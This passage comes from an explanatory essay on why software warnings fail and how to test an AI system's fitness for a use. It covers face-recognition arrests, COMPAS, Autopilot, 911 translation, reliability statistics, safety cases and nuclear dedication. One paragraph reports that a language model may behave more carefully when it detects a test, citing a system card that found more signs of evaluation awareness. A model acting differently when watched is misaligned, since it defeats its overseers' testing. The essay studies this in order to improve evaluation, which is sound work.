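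*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, an ACLU article by Yu and Wessler, names 14 people whom US police are known to have wrongly arrested after a false match. One to three of these arrests happened each year from 2019 to 2025. The ACLU's count had reached 15 by June 2026 (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, ACLU, 2026). The true number is probably higher, since a case can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the list, went to jail in 2021.

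Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, where someone had been stealing from bank accounts. A bank investigator sent a picture of the thief to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from facial recognition, but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the thief had been "recognized". Detectives compared the pictures by eye and did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, and she spent six months in jail.

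In Florida, a facial recognition program gave Robert Dillon a 93% similarity score with a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant. The score measures how similar the program found the two faces, not the chance that they belong to the same man. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and that a restaurant employee picked out his photograph after the match. The ACLU of Florida has sued on his behalf. According to its *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, police left out of their warrant application that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant and that a search of number-plate records had not found Dillon's car nearby.

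The employee's choice was not independent evidence, because a witness will tend to pick the software's best match if police put that person in a lineup with people who look less like the culprit. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups. An officer can therefore treat a match as "only a lead", gather one more piece of evidence, and still arrest the wrong person.

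A second piece of evidence, such as a lineup identification, can also make it harder to sue. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after the victim picked her from a lineup. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025. In the judge's view, the officer was not immediately aware of any evidence that would have ruled her out as an accomplice (Insurance Journal, 2025).

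Detroit had already adopted a more precise rule in 2024, as part of a settlement with another man it had wrongly arrested. Officers may no longer ask for an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage, says the department's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023 and credits the settlement and other policy changes. The customer's own rules seem to have changed behaviour where the general warning had not, though fewer searches do not prove that officers now check matches properly.

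Police officers can also ignore a sound department policy. Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges in a lawsuit that police policy in Florence, Kentucky, treated face recognition matches only as leads, yet a detective had him arrested for cheque fraud based on one. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in November that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial.

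### The dispute over Amazon's threshold

Amazon gave police a specific number, which the Patriot office had not given its crews. After the ACLU tested Amazon's Rekognition program, the company said police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, although its sales material had promoted lower thresholds.

Amazon had a fair technical point, because a higher threshold removes some false matches. But the ACLU had used the default setting. If Amazon believed police should use 99%, it could have made that the default for them.

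Even with a 99% threshold, it would not be safe to act on a match alone. If a blurred photograph of the culprit could pass the threshold, a large enough database can contain strangers who pass it too. A high threshold also misses more true matches, so a detective who gets no results may be tempted to lower it.

### A risk score at a sentencing hearing

Northpointe built COMPAS to help prison and probation staff decide where to place offenders, how to supervise them and what treatment they need. The software gives each person scores from one to ten for the risk of reoffending, based on how people with similar histories have behaved. Courts later began using the scores in sentencing.

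Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included high COMPAS scores and a warning that such scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized".

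Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Nobody can check whether this was true, and the judge may not have known how much the scores had affected the sentence.

The court allowed judges to go on considering COMPAS scores, but ordered that every pre-sentence report containing them must carry written cautions:

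- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had finished testing it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

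The cautions are accurate, but a judge cannot tell from them how much weight to give a score of eight. A test of COMPAS in Wisconsin would have helped more, but none was available. The court cited a 2010 California study in which COMPAS's general reoffending scale met the usual standard for accuracy but its violence scale did not. A judge had no way of knowing whether either scale met that standard in Wisconsin.

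The court's limits are also hard to apply. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone, but may use them as one factor in deciding whether that person would be safe to supervise in the community. In a case like Loomis's, those two questions are nearly the same. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though a judge who has read the score may find that distinction hard to apply.

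The court made little use of what the developer knew. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the history and accuracy of COMPAS, but the court refused. The company's brief would have been biased in its own favor, but the judges could have checked its claims against the studies they already had.

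ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) emphasised the warnings in the ruling. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a page on the website of the vendor, equivant, is subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The page quotes the condition that judges must observe the cautions, but a court official who reads only the subtitle would not learn that Northpointe had built the tool for a purpose other than sentencing.

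### A driver, a dropped phone and Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to keep watching the road. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

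Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla. Their lawyer accepted that McGee had been negligent. But according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*, he argued that Tesla should have made Autopilot switch off when drivers showed signs of distraction, and should not have let them use it on smaller roads it was not designed for. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he also said the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people. According to SAN's *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*, Tesla responded that McGee alone was at fault because he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

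In August 2025 a Florida jury blamed both Tesla and the driver for a 2019 Autopilot crash. The table uses the figures in Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025).

| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the blame | 67% | 33% |
| Share of the $129 million in compensation | About $86 million, which he does not have to pay | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | None | $200 million |

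McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame, but punitive damages raised what it owed to nearly twice the total compensatory damages. A verdict like this gives a developer a strong reason to build limits into its product even when customers are mostly at fault.

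That pressure is weaker when drivers hurt only themselves. Marquette Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% to blame would get nothing from Tesla.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others filed a brief objecting that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). This concern is reasonable if the features are untested or expensive, but weaker if the car already has the sensors and maps to tell which road it is on.

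Enforcement inside the car has limits too. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports federal investigators' finding that a driver in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down in a crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. A car that never let its driver override the software would prevent some crashes like this, but it would be dangerous whenever the software was wrong.

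### Exclusion clauses and emergency calls

Some software licences exclude every use in which a failure could kill someone, such as running a nuclear plant or controlling an aircraft. Such a clause is a clear warning, but a customer can't use it to judge how reliable the program is, because a company can put the same words in the licence of a reliable program or an unreliable one.

These clauses also work badly for products with many uses. A translation service that is harmless in a hotel is life-critical in an emergency call centre. If a software firm builds the service into its own product and sells that product to a call centre, the firm accepts the original licence, and the people who answer the calls may never see it.

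Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, studied a product with this kind of supply chain. A US emergency centre serving a city of 900,000 people had introduced automatic translation in 55 languages for text messages to 911. An outside firm supplied the software, which used Microsoft's cloud service to translate the messages. The centre's staff had received no data on how well the translation worked, and they said Microsoft gave no access to the underlying model. The researchers describe the product as based on a large language model, though they could not confirm its exact design.

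They visited the centre in September 2025 with two colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali, and both had trouble using the system. It handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. Someone who texted for help would not know about these limits, because the system did not disclose that a machine was translating or show which language it had detected.

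Local news coverage made matters worse by suggesting that people could text "instead of relying on language interpreters". The centre already had human interpreters for voice calls and preferred people to call if they safely could. Someone who believed the coverage might text when they could have called and got better service through a human interpreter.

Court and colleagues do not report that anyone came to harm. The system was new, and they had too few messages to measure how often it failed. But two native speakers found serious problems in one visit, so the vendor or the centre could have found them before the launch with very little effort. The centre had apparently never received a warning about Arabic or Nepali, so nobody had ignored one.

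### Why the warnings failed

A warning is useful only if people can tell when it applies to them. The warning about "very long run times" meant nothing to a crew that did not know what the Patriot office considered normal. Calling a match "only a lead" similarly leaves unclear how much more evidence a detective needs to collect. Detroit's rule works better because an officer can see immediately whether a match and a lineup are the only evidence.

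Warnings also get lost between the people who write them and the people who need them. In the Williams case, the word "recognized" hid even the fact that a computer had made the match. In a Cleveland murder case, the police told a judge about one man the software had identified but not about the others, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. According to the reporter Smalley, the police said the decision to use facial recognition was an intelligence-sharing centre's, not theirs. Putting the warning in the result would help, but only if everyone passes on the whole result.

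Advertising reaches more people than manuals do, and it usually promises more. Tesla owners are suing the company over its "self-driving" claims. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's defence that nobody has proved all the owners saw the statement on its website. That may be a good legal argument, but drivers can just as easily miss a warning in a manual. A developer that relies on written limits therefore needs to make the product's name and advertising consistent with those limits.

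Software can enforce a limit only if it can detect when someone crosses it. The Patriot's computer tracked its own running time, so it could have shown an alarm after eight hours. A car can often detect what kind of road it is on. But a face-recognition program cannot detect whether a detective has checked an alibi, and COMPAS cannot detect whether a judge is using its score to choose a treatment programme or a prison term. The customer has to enforce limits on uses like these.

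The customer may also have a reason to take the risk. Checking an alibi takes a detective time and may undo a promising case, while most of the harm from skipping the check falls on an innocent person. Lawsuits can make the customer pay for some of that harm. Detroit paid $300,000 to one man it had wrongly arrested, and TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps is seeking $10 million from Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. But a settlement paid from a city's budget years later may have little effect on the detective who made the arrest.

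Lawyers and economists often ask which party could have prevented a harm most cheaply, because making that party responsible tends to prevent the most harm for the least money. Here the answer varies:

| Failure | Cheapest prevention | Who could have done it |
|---|---|---|
| The Patriot at Dhahran | State a maximum running time in the message | The Army's Patriot office, as developer |
| Wrongful arrests after a match | Check where the suspect was before asking for a warrant | The police, as customer |
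| Rekognition's low threshold | Set a higher default for police | Amazon, as developer |
| COMPAS in sentencing | Send the risk scores to supervision staff, not to the judge | The corrections department, as customer |
| The Key Largo crash | Leave the phone on the floor, or block Autopilot on unsuitable roads | The driver or Tesla |
| Gaps in 911 translation | Ask local speakers to test it before the launch | The vendor or the emergency centre |

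Without COMPAS, judges would lose information that might keep a low-risk offender out of prison. In the Key Largo case, McGee could have prevented that one crash at no expense, while Tesla could have made a single change that reached every driver. The change might not have saved Benavides, since McGee might have reached for his phone even with Autopilot off. But some drivers will always be careless, so across a whole fleet of cars, Tesla's change is probably the cheaper way to prevent crashes.

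### How often people obey a warning

These cases came to light because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often warnings fail. GAO did not report how many Patriot crews restarted their computers after the message of 21 February. A detective who gets a match, checks an alibi and drops the suspect is unlikely to make the news. In 2022, 263 police departments used the program that matched Dillon, and the known wrongful arrests do not show what most of those departments do with a match.

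Suppose one police force properly checks 990 of every 1,000 matches and another checks only 500. Each might have one wrongful arrest reported in the newspapers, and they would look the same to the public. An auditor could tell them apart by picking matches at random and recording what other evidence officers had before they made an arrest. Similarly, a carmaker could count how often drivers switch on an assistance system on roads it isn't intended for, if its cars record where this happens.

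## How fitness for a use can be shown

An auditor who picks cases at random still has to know what counts as a failure. No test can settle whether a program is "highly reliable", because the phrase specifies neither a task nor an error rate. A testable claim has this form: this version, doing this task, in this setting, with these users, causes harmful errors at a rate below r, with a stated level of confidence. A hospital that wants a language model to sort emergency patients might fill it in like this:

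| Part of the claim | The hospital's version |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, with the hospital's own instructions to the model |
| Task | Sorting patients into five levels of urgency |
| Setting | Adults who walk into this emergency department |
| Users | Triage nurses, who see each recommendation and can change it |
| Harmful error | A nurse sends someone who needs immediate care to the waiting room |
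| Rate and confidence | Below 1 in 10,000 patients, with 95% confidence |

Changing any row makes a new claim, which needs its own evidence. The definition of a harmful error leaves the most room for argument. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions, using 9,000 answers from each model. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the middle one adds failures to refuse, and the broadest also adds gibberish. GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Gemma wrote almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%, so the definition can change which model looks worse. Gibberish may be the safer fault for the hospital, because a nurse will see at once that something is wrong.

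Whether a rate of harmful errors is acceptable also depends on the number of patients. At one harmful error per 10,000 visits, a department with 80,000 visits a year would expect eight a year, which may still be fewer than the nurses would make without the model.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the hospital tests the model on n patients and finds no harmful errors. If the true error rate were r, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the hospital needs that chance to be 5% or less:

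(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least about 3 ÷ r

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The formula also means that after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of 3%.

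A claim of fewer than 1 error in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials, and more if any errors occur:

| Errors found | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The hospital should choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose it plans 30,000, finds one error, and continues to 47,000 in the hope of finding no more. A model with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 had a 5% chance of passing at 30,000, and the extension adds nearly 3 percentage points, so the real confidence is about 92% rather than 95%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem for a related quantity, the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind of failure. The method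 recalculates an upper limit on that chance after each result and accounts for the repeated checks, so testers can stop as soon as the limit falls below an agreed threshold.

A good model can also fail the test. One that errs once in 20,000 patients has half the error rate the claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 30,000 patients. *Power analysis*, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies to AI testing, is a way to choose the number of trials that accounts for both this risk and the risk of passing a bad system.

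Showing that a system is unfit usually takes much less work than showing that it is fit. If it fails one case in ten, 30 trials have a 96% chance of exposing at least one failure. Court and colleagues needed only one test session at the 911 centre, using phrases from real text messages with typos, idioms and mixed languages.

Many public safety tests are too small to support claims about rare errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that testers use to check whether a model will produce harmful output. A model with a clean result on 520 prompts could still produce harmful output as often as once in 174 prompts. A clean result on the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, only lowers that limit to once in 701. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of a clean result on a set of 313.

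The hospital can test far fewer cases if it uses only patients who need immediate care. Suppose they make up 1% of its patients. Only they can suffer the error in the claim, so 1 error in 10,000 patients is the same as 1 in 100 of this group. Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 of them is about as informative as finding none in 30,000 patients overall. This test would not detect the opposite mistake, in which the model moves people with minor complaints to the front of the queue. It would also leave out any urgent patients whom the hospital's records wrongly describe as minor cases.

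### When the arithmetic fails

The rule of three works only if the trials resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that testers often already have a collection of cases, but its mix differs from what the system will meet in operation. A hospital's collection might consist mostly of unusual cases that doctors saved for teaching. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that nobody knew how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another.

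A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If it is more careful then, even 30,000 clean trials may not show how it will treat patients. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

The trials also have to be independent, and errors often come in clusters. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomised trial in which one group of clinicians had help from a language model. The main analysis included 4,693 visits to this group of 52 clinicians, or about 90 each. If none of those visits had involved a harmful error, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 in 1,600. But a clinician who misunderstands the model may repeat the mistake with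 many patients. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of visits per clinician and ρ is the correlation between visits to the same clinician. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the divisor would be 1.89. The visits would then be worth about 2,500 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 830. Repeating the same questions has a similar effect. The 9,000 answers in the comparison of GPT-OSS and Gemma came from only 90 prompts, so they are much better evidence about those prompts than about others.

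Someone also has to judge each answer correctly. Looking back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long tests practical, so the doubt was now whether the test could be trusted. At five minutes a case, doctors would need 2,500 hours to mark a model's answers for 30,000 patients. If they marked one correct answer in 1,000 as an error, they would record about 30 errors that never happened, enough to reject a perfect model.

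Results for release 4.2 are only indirect evidence about release 4.3. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program. The hospital can reduce the work of retesting by saving its marked cases and running the new release on them, so that doctors need to examine only the answers that changed. It should withhold those cases from the developer, who might otherwise train the model on them.

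### The limit on proving very high reliability

For some uses, no feasible number of trials is enough to show fitness. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered aircraft software that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for about ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, on average before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. A sound estimate would take even longer because it requires several failures.

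Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 90 million. Without independence, that chance could be as high as about one in 100. Butler and Finelli showed that testing for independence would take an impractical amount of time. Littlewood and Strigini question independence because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A hospital that runs a case through two language models and trusts the answer when they agree faces the same problem, especially if one model was trained on the other's output.

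Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how little a clean record proves by itself. If an observer knows nothing else about a program, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Finding and fixing faults also improves reliability less as testing goes on, because the common faults tend to appear first. In one military control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

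A developer's good reputation is limited evidence that its next product will meet the standard. If all n of its previous products met it, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or 86% after five successes. This formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which may not be true of a new kind of AI model.

These limits are most serious for uses such as flying an aircraft. It is expensive but possible to show that a model sorts patients with fewer than 1 harmful error in 10,000. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit, since what people can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. If testing cannot show that a system meets a requirement, they want people to treat deployment openly as a decision about acceptable risk, and not to overstate the technical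 evidence.

### Why general test scores are weak evidence

A test can be large and well run and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that:

- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks
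- 17.1% picked at least some of their questions at random
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results
- 53.4% offered evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

A mathematics exam that students take without calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will handle larger ones. Medical exam questions have a similar weakness because they usually give all the important symptoms in a tidy paragraph, which patients rarely do. Two reviewers who assessed the same benchmark agreed only moderately well, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the shortage of realistic tasks is too large for their disagreement to explain.

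Comparing a model's scores on several benchmarks helps a little. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of the same ability should agree, and that the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others. But scores on three medical exams may agree only because the exams share the same unrealistic format.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford trial that measured the gap between models' medical knowledge and what people get from using them. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use one of three language models, and a control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a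 search engine.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group, and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete. Many people then failed to pick out the right suggestion, since only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark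 room.

Neither of the usual substitutes for human testing revealed the problem. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while people using them succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients got better results than real people and poorly predicted which cases people would find difficult.

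The participants were acting out invented cases, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at drawing out the missing symptoms, but an exam score would not show whether they are. Other users may also do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants, students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Medical training probably helped the students describe the cases and judge the model's suggestions, though the two trials also used different cases. A hospital that has tested a chatbot with its doctors therefore still has to test it with patients before putting it on its website.

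### Making a safety case

A safety case combines several kinds of evidence when no single test is enough. For the hospital's model, the process might go like this:

1. State the claim in full, as in the table of its parts.
2. List the ways the system could cause harm. The model might misread a symptom, a tired nurse might accept a bad recommendation, or the network might fail.
3. Split the claim into smaller ones that would together make it true.
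4. Attach evidence to each, and write down every assumption.
5. Ask someone who doesn't benefit from approval to look for gaps.
6. List the events that would reopen the case, such as a new release or a rise in errors.

NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, recommends a similar document, called an assurance case, for software in a plant's most important safety systems. Other standards prescribe working methods for developers. Littlewood and Strigini consider this approach reasonable, but in 2011 they found little hard evidence of how well the recommended methods worked.

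Splitting the claim in two can greatly reduce the testing. Suppose the hospital shows that the model makes the harmful recommendation for fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, and that nurses catch nine out of ten such recommendations. Together these give the required 1 in 10,000. The first part takes 3,000 trials without the harmful recommendation. For the second, the hospital could plant 100 bad recommendations in a simulated shift. If the nurses caught 95, their true catch rate would probably be at least about 90%. Because either estimate might be wrong, the confidence in the combined figure could be as low as 90%.

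The test's weak point is its assumption that nurses will catch the model's real mistakes as often as the planted ones. A heart attack that feels like indigestion may mislead both the model and the nurse, much as a hard input can make several versions of a program fail. The planted errors need to include difficult cases like this one, and the nurses should be as busy as they are on a normal night.

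### Running a silent trial

In a *silent trial*, the customer runs a model on live cases but hides its output from staff, as Mass General Brigham did with the sepsis model. A hospital could run one in six steps:

1. Write down the claim, the number of cases and the pass mark before seeing any results.
2. Connect the exact release to live records, including those with missing or misspelt entries.
3. Hide the output from the staff who treat patients, so that it cannot influence the care or the outcomes.
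4. Ask clinicians who haven't seen the output to decide what the right answer was in each case.
5. Compare the model with those answers and with what staff actually did, overall and for groups such as patients who don't speak English.
6. If the model passes, switch it on in one area and keep checking a random sample. If it fails, reject it, or adjust it and test it on new cases.

A department with 80,000 visits a year would see 30,000 patients in about four and a half months. The hospital must also decide in advance what to do if someone running the trial sees that the model flagged a dangerously ill patient whom staff missed. Patient safety comes first, so that person should alert the staff and record that the trial influenced the case.

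The model receives ordinary records in the ordinary way, so its input contains few signs of a test. But this trial measures only what the model recommends, and the Oxford trial showed how much can go wrong between a recommendation and a person's decision. The last step therefore starts with one area, so the hospital can find out whether nurses overrule good recommendations or accept bad ones before the whole department depends on the model.

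### How nuclear plants approve ordinary products

Nuclear plants in the United States can use products that were not designed for nuclear safety through a formal procedure called *commercial-grade dedication*, in which the buyer verifies an ordinary product for a safety use and takes responsibility for it. The industry developed the procedure in the late 1980s, when many suppliers had given up the special quality programmes that nuclear work requires and plants increasingly wanted ordinary commercial equipment. *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996), from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, extended it to software-based equipment.

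Suppose a plant wants to use an ordinary digital controller in a system that cools the reactor:

1. *Define the job.* Engineers work out what the controller must do, what it must never do, the conditions it will face and how it could fail.
2. *Choose the critical characteristics.* These are the features that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the controller will do its safety job. They include physical features such as size, performance features such as response time, and dependability, which depends heavily on how carefully the vendor wrote and tested the software.
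3. *Verify each one.* The plant can test the controller after delivery, survey the vendor's quality controls, watch work at the vendor's site, or study the product's performance record.
4. *Record the reasons.* The file should let another qualified engineer reach the same conclusion.
5. *Keep the approval valid.* The plant evaluates each software update before installing it, and arranges for the vendor to report defects.

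Under EPRI's guideline, testing alone is not enough for software, and many digital devices need a combination of tests, a vendor survey and a study of the performance record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs* states that checking the part number and the vendor's certificates is also not enough. A good record in other industries counts only if it is relevant to the job at the plant. Approval for one job does not carry over to another, because a slow response that is harmless in one system may be dangerous in another.

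US federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 21.3 Definitions*) make the organisation that carries out the dedication responsible for evaluating and reporting defects and for keeping auditable records. That organisation can be the plant, the manufacturer or a third party. A plant that does the work itself takes on many duties that would otherwise fall to the vendor.

Like the plant, a hospital buying a general-purpose model is a small customer for a product with many other uses. EPRI's guideline advises plants to find out early whether a vendor will allow a survey and commit to reporting problems. Vendors may be more willing if the plant pays for their time and signs a confidentiality agreement. The guideline also warns plants not to let a vendor update the software automatically during maintenance, but a hospital that uses a model over the internet may have little control over when the model changes.

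A language model would also be much harder to dedicate than a simple controller, because engineers can list nearly everything the controller does but not everything a chatbot might write. The hospital would do better to dedicate a narrow product that accepts a patient's record and returns one of five urgency levels. Even then, the hospital might be unable to learn how the developer tests new releases. Under the US nuclear rules, a product qualifies for dedication only if the buyer can verify all of its critical characteristics. EPRI's guideline likewise says that dedicating a product with a critical shortcoming may be impossible "at any cost". Applying the same rule to AI would exclude some products that work well, but hospitals would no longer have to rely on a vendor's unverified claims about something essential.

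Small hospitals could not do all this alone. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1402* proposed letting nuclear plants use a certificate from an accredited outside body as evidence of a product's dependability, so that they might not each have to survey the same vendor. The certificate would show that the product meets IEC 61508, an international safety standard, but each plant would still have to verify the other critical characteristics for its own use. Similarly, an outside tester could examine an AI developer once for many hospitals, and each hospital would still run its own silent trial.

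### Who can supply the evidence

The table shows who could supply each kind of evidence for a model that sorts emergency patients. An outside tester can do much more if the developer and the hospital give it access.

| Evidence | Developer | Customer | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether test questions were in the training data | Can check its own records | Usually cannot check | Can check if the developer opens its records |
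| How carefully the developer tests and controls releases | Can provide its procedures and test records | Can survey the developer if it agrees | Can survey once for many customers |
| What changed in a new release | Can list the changes and known faults | Can rerun its stored cases | Can compare releases independently |
| Error rate on local patients | Needs the customer's data | Can run a silent trial | Can design the trial and mark the answers |
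| How people use the output | Can test with volunteers | Can test with its own staff and patients | Can run a randomised trial |
| Very rare errors | Can collect reports from all its customers | Usually has too few cases | Can pool results from many customers |
| What would happen without the model | Usually does not know | Can measure current errors and delays | Can check the customer's figures |

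## How a claim of fitness can be challenged

A challenge to a claim of fitness needs someone with the right to bring it, a way to get the evidence, a judge whose decision counts, and a remedy worth having. Every existing route is weak on at least one of these. For example, a hospital can have good evidence that a program misses urgent patients and still fail to get the developer to act.

| Route | Who can use it | Where the evidence comes from | Who decides | What the winner gets |
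|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of warranty | The buyer | The buyer's records, and documents a court orders the seller to produce | A court or arbitrator | Money, often up to a cap |
| Product liability | The injured person | Much the same | A court | Compensation for the injury |
| Public enforcement | A state attorney general or a consumer agency | Documents the agency can demand before it sues | A court, or the parties in a settlement | Corrected advertising and sometimes penalties or refunds |
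| Independent review | Whoever the developer lets in | Whatever the developer shows them | Nobody | Publicity |

### What a sales contract promises

Nearly every US state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for business dealings. Section 2-315 of the code contains the *implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose*, a promise that the law adds to a sale even if the seller never makes it.

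Suppose a hospital tells a vendor that it wants to sort walk-in emergency patients by urgency and that a third of them are children. It asks which program would suit. The vendor recommends one, and the hospital buys it for $80,000 a year. Four months later, nurses notice that the program keeps rating seriously ill children as minor cases, because the vendor trained it almost entirely on adults. The hospital has a claim if:

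- the vendor had reason to know the hospital's purpose, which the hospital had put in writing
- the vendor had reason to know that the hospital was relying on its skill or judgement, as a request for a recommendation suggests
- the hospital did rely on it
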